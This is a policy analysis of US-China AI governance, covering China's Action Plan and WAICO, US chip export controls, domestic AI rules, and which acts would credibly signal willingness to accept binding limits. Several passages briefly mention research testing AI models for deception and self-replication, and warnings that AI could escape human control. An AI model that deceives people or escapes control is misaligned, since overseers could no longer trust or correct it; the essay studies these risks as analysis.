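| 11 | A leading role for the UN, including its AI panel and Dialogue | Institutions |
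| 12 | Training, joint laboratories and shared data for developing countries | Aid |
| 13 | Exchanges among companies, researchers and officials | Institutions |

Seven of the 13 points are mainly about aid and access, and only one is mainly about safety. None would restrain China in a way that another country could check. Point 9 comes closest, because its regular safety assessments would apply to AI in China's hospitals and schools, but China would carry out those assessments itself.

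Point 10 includes sharing information about threats, which could be a costly signal if China had to disclose failures in its own laboratories, but the Plan does not require this. It uses verbs such as "explore", "promote" and "advocate", and sets no deadlines. Point 12 proposes that countries recognize one another's safety assessments. This has more potential as a signal, since regulators would need to know how their counterparts test a model before relying on the result. The Plan does not mention military AI, which the 2023 Initiative addressed in one sentence.

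It is also unclear who is supposed to carry out the Plan. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, noted in its *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) that the Plan appeared under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and that no ministry had publicly taken responsibility for it.

On September 1, 2025, Xi added a Global Governance Initiative, which deals with international institutions in general and lists AI among the subjects that need better rules. Its five principles are sovereign equality, respect for international law, multilateralism, putting people first and practical results. A government could cite sovereign equality to support a binding limit that applied equally to every country, but it could also cite the principle to refuse inspections.

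### What China had built by late 2026

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. Geopolitechs (2025) reported that it would tentatively be based in Shanghai, and Concordia AI found too few details to judge what effect it might have. On July 16, 2026, China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that promotes cooperation and keeps AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

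Eight more countries had joined by early August, bringing the total to 37. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists them all, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran. The United States, India, Japan and the EU member states are not on the list. WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although China still says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

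According to SESEC, a Council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The organization's three priorities are building members' AI skills, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. SESEC's description of the agreement lists no power to inspect laboratories or penalize members. As of August, WAICO had not settled who would lead it. China appears not to have published a budget or staff numbers, and Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), wrote that little was known about its funding. She thought it seemed mostly to group together work that China was already doing with individual countries.

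China has given figures for some of the aid it promises. At the 2026 conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. PBS News' *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reports that he also offered 30 countries a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings. China plans AI cooperation centers with the African Union, the Arab League and other regional groups, and already has one in Malaysia for Southeast Asia.

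The training program offers 1,000 places a year. If these were divided evenly among WAICO's 36 other members, each would get about 28 a year. China has not said what the places will cost. If each cost $10,000, a figure assumed here for illustration, all 5,000 would cost $50 million. In 2025 one Chinese company, Alibaba, announced plans to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years, roughly a thousand times as much.

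A headquarters is a sunk cost once China has paid for it, while the secretariat and the training are installment costs. These costs are evidence that China means to keep helping developing countries with AI. The follow-up to the Action Plan also suggests that its safety proposals matter less to Beijing than other parts. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that China's main economic planning agency and other departments issued a plan covering data, computing power and open-source development. Other ministries published proposals on AI ethics and AI agents the same week. The safety proposals have produced nothing as concrete as 5,000 training places.

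### What an unwilling government would offer

China's proposals for global AI governance look a lot like what a government would offer if it wanted to lead the developing world on AI without accepting any limits on itself. Such a government would promise training and infrastructure, which win friends and customers. It would defend every country's equal right to develop AI and praise the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes. It would probably add a section on safety to make the offer look responsible.

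Such a government would leave out anything that let other countries slow or inspect Chinese AI. China's texts do not set a level of capability at which developers must stop, provide for foreign inspection of Chinese laboratories, require reports of serious failures or restrict China's own weapons.

Chinese officials had heard of stricter ideas. Concordia AI describes a meeting in Shanghai from July 22 to 25, 2025, just before the Action Plan came out, where Chinese and foreign experts called for verifiable "red lines" that AI systems must not cross. The signatories included Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The Plan was probably finished by then, but participants at an earlier meeting in the same series, held in Beijing in March 2024, had already called for red lines.

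The omissions from these texts are weak evidence of bad faith, because a Chinese government willing to make concessions could also save them for negotiations with Washington. It would gain nothing by offering them in a plan aimed at Africa and Southeast Asia. Gorbachev announced his troop cuts without asking for anything in return, but most governments prefer to trade concessions.

The aid also does little to distinguish the two types of government. Although it is easy to observe and fairly expensive to fake, it brings diplomatic support and markets for Chinese technology, which both types want. The proposals differ more in how easily China could reverse them. Beijing could drop the Action Plan's safety proposals without telling anyone, whereas abandoning WAICO would disappoint 36 other governments and embarrass China, which hosts its office in Shanghai. WAICO therefore commits China to some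 extent, but mainly to its promise of help.

WAICO would be a good place for China to send a more costly signal, because no other member appears to build models close to the most advanced. A WAICO rule on such models would therefore at first restrain only China. Beijing could propose such a rule and let experts from Brazil or Indonesia inspect China's leading laboratories. Washington would have reason to doubt inspectors from an organization that China hosts, but letting them in would still be a signal, because a government unwilling to accept limits would be reluctant to do so.

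### The debate over Beijing's sincerity

Many Western analysts see WAICO as a bid for influence. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls it a way for China to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries toward Chinese technology. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that WAICO could make China's approach, including state control of information, seem normal even if it never replaced existing institutions. In ASPI's *AI Under Heaven*, Alex Colville argues that WAICO shouldn't be dismissed for having members that are weak in AI, because their weakness lets China set the agenda.

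Some think China mainly wants relief from American chip controls. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up.

McGuire cites China's complaints in Geneva and Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. Carnegie Endowment (2026) interprets the complaints as McGuire does.

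China's own statements support this view. When Li proposed WAICO, he listed a shortage of AI chips among the challenges, according to News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that Xi urged countries at the 2026 conference to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI. But a government that sincerely wanted AI limits would also want more chips, so these complaints are better evidence of China's other goals than of whether it would keep a limit.

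Other observers see real concern in China about losing control of AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that worries about AI safety were spreading quickly among the country's scientific and political elite. Concordia AI cites Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, in April 2025. At a conference that July, Zheng warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Yu Xiaohui, head of a government-affiliated research academy, warned at the same conference that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

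Chinese scientists have also studied severe AI risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing them and tested 18 leading models for abilities such as deception and self-replication. Concordia AI helped write the framework, so it is not a neutral judge of the work's importance. The research makes it harder to dismiss Chinese concern as a show for foreigners, though even a government unwilling to cooperate would want to know whether its models might escape control.

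The Chinese wording of Xi's 2026 speech offers some evidence of how the leadership views AI risks. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina that Chinese policy has long called for AI to be "controllable" (可控), which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the speech, Xi also spoke of "loss of control" (失控), apparently his first known use of the term for AI. He distinguished risks inherent in AI from those that follow from its use (内生和衍生风险). Arcesati thinks this language could reflect a new worry about unpredictable systems, but she isn't sure that Chinese leaders share the concerns of the international AI safety community. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal treated human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgment and power.

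Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group suggests in the same forum that concern and ambition may go together. When Chinese models lagged well behind, officials saw the dangers of advanced models as distant. As the models approach the frontier, the dangers become more immediate, and China also has more reason to convince foreign customers and governments that it takes safety seriously. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic and whether action will follow.

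The combined explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for the scientists' warnings, Xi's new vocabulary and the Action Plan's emphasis on access. But even if China's leaders are completely sincere about the danger, they might not accept a binding limit. Leaders who feared losing control of AI might tighten their own supervision of companies and still refuse to let foreigners check it. An American official involved in the Biden-era talks recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was at first uninterested in discussing AI safety, then warmed to it partly because it saw little downside. Beijing may have been sincere, but a rival could not tell that from its willingness to join talks with so little downside.

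### How Washington answered

The Trump administration has rejected global AI governance entirely rather than test China's offer. In July 2025, three days before China released its Action Plan, Washington published its own AI strategy, with a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI, according to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026).

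This makes China's proposals less risky to offer, because a government that is confident its rival will refuse can propose almost anything without having to deliver it. American officials could have learned more by asking for details, such as which Chinese models would undergo the tests in point 10 and whether foreign experts could see the results. A vague reply would have been some evidence that Beijing was unwilling to go further, and a specific one would have given Washington details to hold Beijing to.

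### The problem of the trailing state

If China were to propose a limit on the most capable AI models, its support would be hard to interpret because China is behind the United States. McGuire put the American lead at eight months in 2026. ASPI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap on tests of offensive hacking, where the best Chinese models with downloadable weights matched closed models released about four months earlier. The gap was about seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks.

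The following example assumes that China is eight months behind, that both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, and that a limit lasts two years.

| Terms of the limit | Progress the US gives up | Progress China gives up | China's gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country stops where it is | 24 months | 24 months | 8 months |
| Both stop at today's US level | 24 months | 16 months | None |
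| Both stop at the level the US would reach in 12 months | 12 months | 4 months | None |
| Both stop at the level the US would reach in 18 months | 6 months | None | 2 months |

In the last case, China could back the limit without changing its plans, and its gap with the United States would still shrink from eight months to two. Even a Chinese government with no interest in safety might support any of the last three versions. Support for the first would be stronger evidence of such an interest, because China would be agreeing to stay behind. The example probably overstates China's advantage if Chinese companies rely on American models to progress, since they would also slow down once American companies stopped.

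The United States would likewise reveal little about its intentions by proposing that each country stop where it is. If it refused to stop at today's US level, that would be weak evidence of bad faith, since even a willing government might not want to give up its whole lead to a rival it didn't trust.

McGuire argues that Beijing will not accept meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up, and that Washington should tighten chip controls until its lead is 18 to 24 months. He thinks China would then value limits on American AI enough to accept and obey limits of its own. This might work, but it would rely on China's fear of being caught rather than on its good intentions. McGuire also says that an agreement would currently be impossible to verify, and a longer lead might not fix that, even if better American models helped to detect cheating. Tighter controls could also convince Beijing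 that American talk of safety was a way to hold China back.

As the gap closes, Chinese support for a limit becomes more informative. If China were only four months behind, it would give up 20 months of progress instead of 16 by stopping at today's US level, and it would gain less ground on the United States. If it caught up, both governments would give up the same amount. Lu's observation that Chinese leaders have paid more attention to safety as their models improved is therefore mildly encouraging, because a government that only wanted to slow the leader would have had the most reason to press for limits when it was further behind. So far, though, the change is in Chinese leaders' statements, and Beijing has not proposed a cap.

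China already leads in models that anyone can download, which are central to its appeal in developing countries. China would lose more than the United States from a limit on releasing the most capable models this way, so agreeing to one would be stronger evidence that it is willing to accept limits than supporting a cap on frontier AI would be. Xi endorsed "open source and openness" (开源开放) at the 2026 conference, but Colville points out that the slogan is vague enough to let Beijing withhold its best models later. If Beijing did so on its own to stop foreigners from copying Chinese technology, that would show little about its willingness to accept limits. Agreeing to the same restriction in a treaty with outside checks would be much harder to explain as self-interest.

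## Chip controls and domestic rules as evidence of intentions

Declarations and proposals cost governments little, but the United States and China have also taken steps on AI that cost somebody money. The United States gives up sales of advanced chips to keep them out of Chinese hands. China makes its own companies test, register and label AI products before the public can use them. Even so, such steps are weak evidence that a government would accept a binding limit if a government unwilling to accept one would have taken them anyway for other reasons.

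### How the chip controls work

Training and running the strongest AI models takes thousands of specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license to sell the most advanced chips to China. The controls also cover chipmaking machines and many chips made abroad with American technology.

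The Trump administration loosened these controls before it tightened them. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip from its older Hopper generation. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on export licenses for such chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The revision required an independent laboratory to check every shipment and the buyer to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The chips also passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

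After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license. AsiaOne quotes him as seeing "a paucity of orders" from Chinese companies while China tried to develop its own chips. However, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended in October. That was about 2% of the $115.8 billion total revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter.

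On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, disclosed that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### The tightening before Shenzhen

On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS released a rule on rented computing power. Chinese companies could not import the best American chips, but they could rent access to them at data centers in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, was using about 2,300 chips this way.

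Under the new rule, a seller needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centers that already provide this much computing power have 90 days from November 19, when the rule took effect, to obtain a license.

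The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau considers chips sent there unusually likely to end up with forbidden buyers. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the seller reports the sale. The rule on rented computing also exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

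Washington was recruiting partners at the same time. On November 15 the State Department announced that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) lists the nine as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to reduce dependence on China for chips, minerals and energy equipment. The declaration sets up five working groups but includes no common list of controlled technologies or binding export restrictions.

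The declaration is therefore cheap talk about a supply chain and mentions no limit on what its signatories may build. Signing it does not seem to have protected them from Washington, since Singapore appeared on the list of five risky countries the next day. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI, much as Xi had in 2023.

### What the lost sales reveal

The controls impose significant costs on the American companies whose technology they are meant to protect, according to a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York cited by Asia Society. The study estimated that affected suppliers had lost $130 billion in market value. In 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted markets had usually provided 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. A fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue in the latest quarter would have been about $21 billion, nearly nine times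 what it sold to China under license. Its actual loss is smaller, because it can sell many of the same chips elsewhere.

An American government unwilling to accept any limit on AI would have gladly given up the export revenue, because denying China chips would help it build as fast as possible while its rival fell behind. A government willing to accept limits might impose the same controls to protect its lead until it had an agreement. Giving up the revenue does separate governments that care a great deal about staying ahead from those that would rather have the money, but it shows resolve rather than willingness to be limited.

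An administration determined to stay ahead might still accept a limit that bound both countries, especially one that preserved the American lead. The chip controls are therefore weak evidence either way about American willingness to accept such a limit.

BIS says the new rule is meant to prevent the use of advanced models for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation, which sounds closer to AI safety. The rule would be oddly selective if those dangers were the whole motive, because an American company in Malaysia can still buy the chips and train a model with the same abilities. The rule also rescinds a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that included a control on exporting the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work. BIS had already decided not to enforce that regulation.

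In 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum. This is better evidence that American officials regard some models as dangerous, because an American company lost foreign customers as a result. But the United States could keep using the models itself, whereas a binding limit would require it to give up something at home.

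The timing of the November rule at first seems to reveal more about US intentions. BIS released it on the day Trump left for Asia. In ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. An administration that mainly wanted to seem agreeable in Shenzhen would have waited another week.

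A domestic scandal may better explain the rule's timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the affair. Congress was also likely to ask why the gap had stayed open so long. The rule did little visible harm to the meeting. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

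Who wrote the rule may trouble Beijing more than when it was issued. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the AI talks. Six days after he called for sharing lessons about testing models, his department helped cut Chinese companies off from the computing power to train them. Both policies may be sincere, but Chinese officials who suspect that safety is an excuse for holding China back now have a stronger argument.

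China's small orders for the H200 may also be a costly signal. In 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told some companies to avoid certain Nvidia chips and buy domestic ones. If Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H200, it accepted slower AI development now to depend less on the United States later. That sacrifice would show resolve to catch up rather than willingness to stop. But the tariff and the screening of remote users may also have deterred buyers.

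### Controls as something to trade

Some people see the controls as preparation for an agreement. China wants American chips and access to American cloud computing, so withholding them gives Washington something to offer in return for limits on AI. On this view, a government willing to make a deal has more reason to accept the lost sales than an unwilling one, which would never make the offer.

The argument has some support in recent practice. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that governments once changed export controls only when the threat or the technology changed, never as leverage in negotiations, and that this began to shift under the Biden administration. The Trump administration has gone further. In November 2025, it suspended for one year a rule that extended controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, as part of a trade truce, according to the Bureau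 of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). China suspended restrictions on rare earth minerals in the same deal. Trump's remark about Lutnick suggests that officials may also have delayed restrictions for the sake of good relations.

These cases show that Washington will trade away controls, but it did so for minerals and calm and got no limits on AI. They also show how easily it imposes and lifts them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* reviewed the first month of 2026, when H200 sales reopened just as Congress was discussing curbs on cloud access, and found that American policy was sending mixed signals about its aims. A rival that sees controls relaxed in January and tightened in November has reason to doubt that any concession would last.

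NATO handled a similar problem more clearly before the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In 1979 it decided to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe and, in the same decision, offered to negotiate about them. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union removed all its comparable missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the offer at first, but it knew what it would have to do to keep the American missiles out.

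The United States has made no such public offer about chips. Under the November rule, companies can apply for licenses and the public can comment, but the rule lists nothing the Chinese government could do to have the restrictions lifted. Bessent said after Shenzhen that a continued American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. If the administration believes that, it would be reluctant to give up the lead in exchange for a promise it could not check. The controls could still become useful in a bargain, but until Washington attaches a condition that Beijing can meet, they are evidence only that the United States wants China to have fewer chips.

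### What China requires of its companies

Beijing regulates AI products at home more closely than Washington does. Its main rules on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, took effect on August 15, 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a noticeable mark and one in the file's metadata.

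Registration can delay a product. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. American rivals did not face this wait at home. Companies that register also have to build sets of test questions, filter their training data and employ staff to deal with the regulator.

China's regulator enforces its rules, at least against small products. In June 2025 it reported that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and penalized about 3,700 accounts. The campaign's targets included unregistered services, apps that digitally undress people in photographs, and voice cloning without consent. These figures are good evidence that Beijing could make its companies obey a limit on AI, but not that it would agree to one.

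The 2024 standard that companies used to prepare for registration shows what worried the regulator most. It lists 31 risks in five groups, the first of which is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial violations, harm to individual rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields. A company needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. It must also answer nearly all of a second set that it should not refuse, so a company cannot pass by making the model refuse every question about politics.

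The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with making weapons. Under a separate clause, companies should pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, and to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons, but the clause requires no test and sets no pass mark.

### The problem of mixed motives

China's rules cost its firms something, but a government that cared only about controlling information would have imposed most of them anyway. It would want to approve chatbots before their public release, know who ran them and trace fake videos. A government focused on industrial planning would want some of the same rules, because registration lets the state see what companies are building and helps keep foreign chatbots out of the market. Beijing also softened its first draft of the 2023 rules after companies and experts complained, dropping strict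 demands that a model's training data and output be accurate.

The scope of each rule can help separate the motives. The 2023 rules exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This exemption fits a concern about what citizens might read much better than a concern about a model that could escape control or design a pathogen, because such a model could do harm inside the laboratory that trained it, or abroad.

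| Chinese measure | Legal force | Motives that would produce it anyway | What concern about dangerous capabilities adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of public services (2023) | Binding | Censorship, industrial policy | Nothing clear |
| Labels on AI-generated content (2025) | Binding | Censorship, prevention of fraud | Nothing clear |
| Ethics review of research (2023) | Binding | Control of opinion, research ethics | Outside experts review highly autonomous systems used where safety is at stake |
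| Testing standard (2024) | Used for registration | Censorship, consumer protection | Advice on deception, self-copying and weapons |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | Voluntary | Industrial policy, reputation abroad | Warnings about loss of control and weapons |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (in force 2026) | Binding, but sets developers no specific AI duty | Industrial policy, state security | A general commitment to monitor AI risks |

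The measures that can be explained only by concern about dangerous capabilities are advisory, while those that bind companies have other explanations. The ethics review is a partial exception. This pattern is consistent with a leadership that has begun to worry about advanced AI but does not yet want to slow its companies down, and also with one that includes the warnings because foreign governments like to see them.

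A rule can be sincere even if it also serves another motive. China's leaders may want both political control and protection against runaway AI, and the registration system could later serve the second aim. But an observer cannot tell from the rule itself whether they want both. Almost any government with China's interest in censorship would require registration, so an observer learns about as little from it as from a pledge that nearly every government would sign.

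Suppose instead that Beijing extended its rules to models that companies use only internally, and required companies to test whether those models help with weapons or try to evade human control. Censorship would explain very little of that change. If, to invent some figures, 40% of willing governments and 20% of unwilling ones would make it, an observer's estimate of the chance that Beijing is willing would rise from 30% to 46%. The figure for unwilling governments is fairly high because a government can supervise companies strictly at home and still refuse limits from abroad.

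### Washington's rules and the states'

Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report safety tests of the largest models, which is the closest the US government has come to a binding rule on dangerous capabilities. The requirement applied to American companies at home, and neither censorship nor the wish to sell more chips explains it. But the order did not forbid companies to build anything, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Congress does not appear to have replaced it with a statute.

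The Trump administration kept some testing. In its July 2025 strategy, it told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most advanced models for risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. American companies take part voluntarily. As with public testing facilities, even a government unwilling to reach an agreement would want these tests, partly to see how American models compare with China's.

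State governments have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike the Chinese rules of 2023, it also requires companies to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Concern about dangerous capabilities is the only good explanation for these laws, but they require disclosure rather than restraint, and no state can make an agreement with China on behalf of the United States.

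That same month Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a group to challenge state AI laws in court. He also called for a single national framework, and companies can fairly complain about having to follow 50 sets of rules. But an administration that cared about catastrophic risk could have proposed a national version of California's law before attacking the states' rules. The administration took a similar position abroad in June 2026, when the United States led nearly three dozen countries in a declaration that favored pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

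China's national government has binding rules for its companies, but they mostly concern information. In the United States, the rules that most clearly address catastrophic risk come from states, and the national government has resisted state regulation. Neither pattern is good evidence of willingness to accept a limit. The evidence is somewhat worse for the US national government, because it worked to remove rules, whereas Beijing has just not written them. But American companies have to obey the state laws whatever the president thinks, and a Chinese observer can read what the companies publish.

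Trump changed his tone on AI in the autumn of 2026. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on November 19, the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

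The two November statements are compatible if Trump wants light rules. A president willing to limit AI might also set his condition about China, since a limit that bound both countries would not leave the United States behind. But an unwilling president could have said the same to reassure voters, and Trump said it around the time of midterm elections in which AI was an issue. Both remarks are cheap talk, and so is the announcement of a task force. The task force would be a more informative signal if it could delay the release of an American model that failed a test, because the administration would then be accepting a burden at home, whereas its chip controls mostly burden China.

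## Acts that would show willingness to accept binding limits

Stricter domestic rules would burden the country that adopts them, but its rival would also want to know whether the government would let outsiders check its work.

Patell and Guest give one of the fullest accounts of how a state could make restraint believable. They discuss an American promise not to threaten other countries' survival, but much of their reasoning also applies to limits on building AI, and to China.

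### Why several measures may work together

In Patell and Guest's formal model, State A is either restrained or aggressive and will soon gain overwhelming power through AI. State B sees A's signal and decides whether to attack before that happens. Sunk and installment costs never show B which type A is, because an aggressive A would bear them and exploit its power later. Tying hands can work without revealing A's type. If A would lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain by dominating B, even an aggressive A will keep the promise, so B can hold back. A large enough penalty could likewise make an unwilling government obey a limit on AI.

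The model also shows how easily doubts about the future can undo a promise. Let p be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before it gains power, c the cost to B of attacking now, and V the loss to B if A later exploits its power. B waits only if

p ≤ c / V.

If B would lose 10 by attacking and 100 by being dominated, B attacks once it sees more than a 10% chance of such a change.

Patell and Guest suggest several practical measures, starting with regular diplomatic talks. These are cheap talk, but they provide fresh evidence each time officials change and help Washington find out whether its rivals believe it. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Hardware might one day provide a foreclosure guarantee by stopping developers from giving a system especially threatening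 abilities, though the technology could take several years to build.

An American president could also appoint officials with a record of restraint. The government could publish any change to a model's specification. The Pentagon could stop withholding details of its most secret AI-derived weapons from most members of the congressional defense committees, and Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike.

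None of these measures would be enough alone, but Patell and Guest think several together might be, because one can make up for another's weakness. For example, officials could quietly rewrite a model's specification unless a rule forced them to do it in public and Congress was ready to object. The measures also need not work indefinitely, since a rival may need reassurance only until it catches up.

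Combining several measures works best when different people control them. Suppose that each of three measures has a 40% chance of failing when a government is tempted to break its word. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is about 6%. If one president can cancel all three, that chance is still 40%. Congress, the courts and private companies give the United States some independent checks. China has fewer, so Beijing would need to rely more on measures that involve foreigners, such as inspections.

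### Seven acts compared

| Act | Main cost | When the government pays | What the rival can observe | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening one large computing site first | Secrecy | At once, and at each visit | That site, but no others | Easy, though inspectors keep what they learned |
| Declaring large training runs and allowing checks | Secrecy about plans and progress | With every run | Declared runs, once the tools exist | Easy |
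| Passing a law that caps its own training if the rival reciprocates | A fight at home, then lost progress | Mostly later | The law, but not compliance | Slow in the United States, quick in China |
| Announcing a time-limited pause alone | Lost progress | During the pause | Very little without inspectors | The pause ends by itself |
| Reporting a damaging incident of its own | Embarrassment and clues to its weaknesses | At once | The report, but not what it leaves out | Impossible |
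| Ratifying a treaty with inspections | Secrecy and freedom of action | For as long as the treaty lasts | Whatever inspectors may visit | Usually possible after a notice period |
| Trading chip access for monitoring | Part of the US lead; Chinese secrecy | On delivery, then throughout monitoring | How buyers use the traded chips | Hard to recover chips, easy to expel monitors |

Opening a data center to inspectors would be harder politically for the United States than for China, because private companies own most of the largest American sites and would probably resist. A president who overcame that resistance would show some determination. Beijing could order a company to admit inspectors, but it would give up more secrecy, since outsiders know less about Chinese data centers. Inspectors might learn how well China's own chips perform and how many restricted American chips it has obtained.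 Either government could fake the gesture by opening an old site and keeping its newest one closed, and either could bar the inspectors later. Either might also have another motive, such as winning foreign customers.

A declaration of training runs would state which chips a developer was using, for how long, and how much computation the runs used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared work is what the developer claims from ruling out undeclared work. To check declared work, inspectors could rerun samples of the training on computers that both sides trust. A government unwilling to accept limits would declare its commercial runs and leave out military ones.

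Declarations would go beyond what either government now requires. American companies already publish some safety information under state laws, but they would object to showing Chinese inspectors their plans. China's rules on generative AI exempt models that companies do not offer to the public, so declaring those would be a bigger change for Beijing. China might have another reason to advertise a large run, since the run would suggest that American chip controls had failed. Each new declaration would be an installment cost, and either government could stop making declarations at any time.

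A country that passed a law capping its own training once its rival did the same would give up little until the rival acted, so an unwilling government could pass one expecting the rival to refuse. The wording of the trigger matters because, if the president alone decides whether China has reciprocated, an unwilling president can always decide that it has not. Congress passed a comparable law in 1992, banning American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India's tests in May 1998 ended the legal ban, but the United States did not resume testing.

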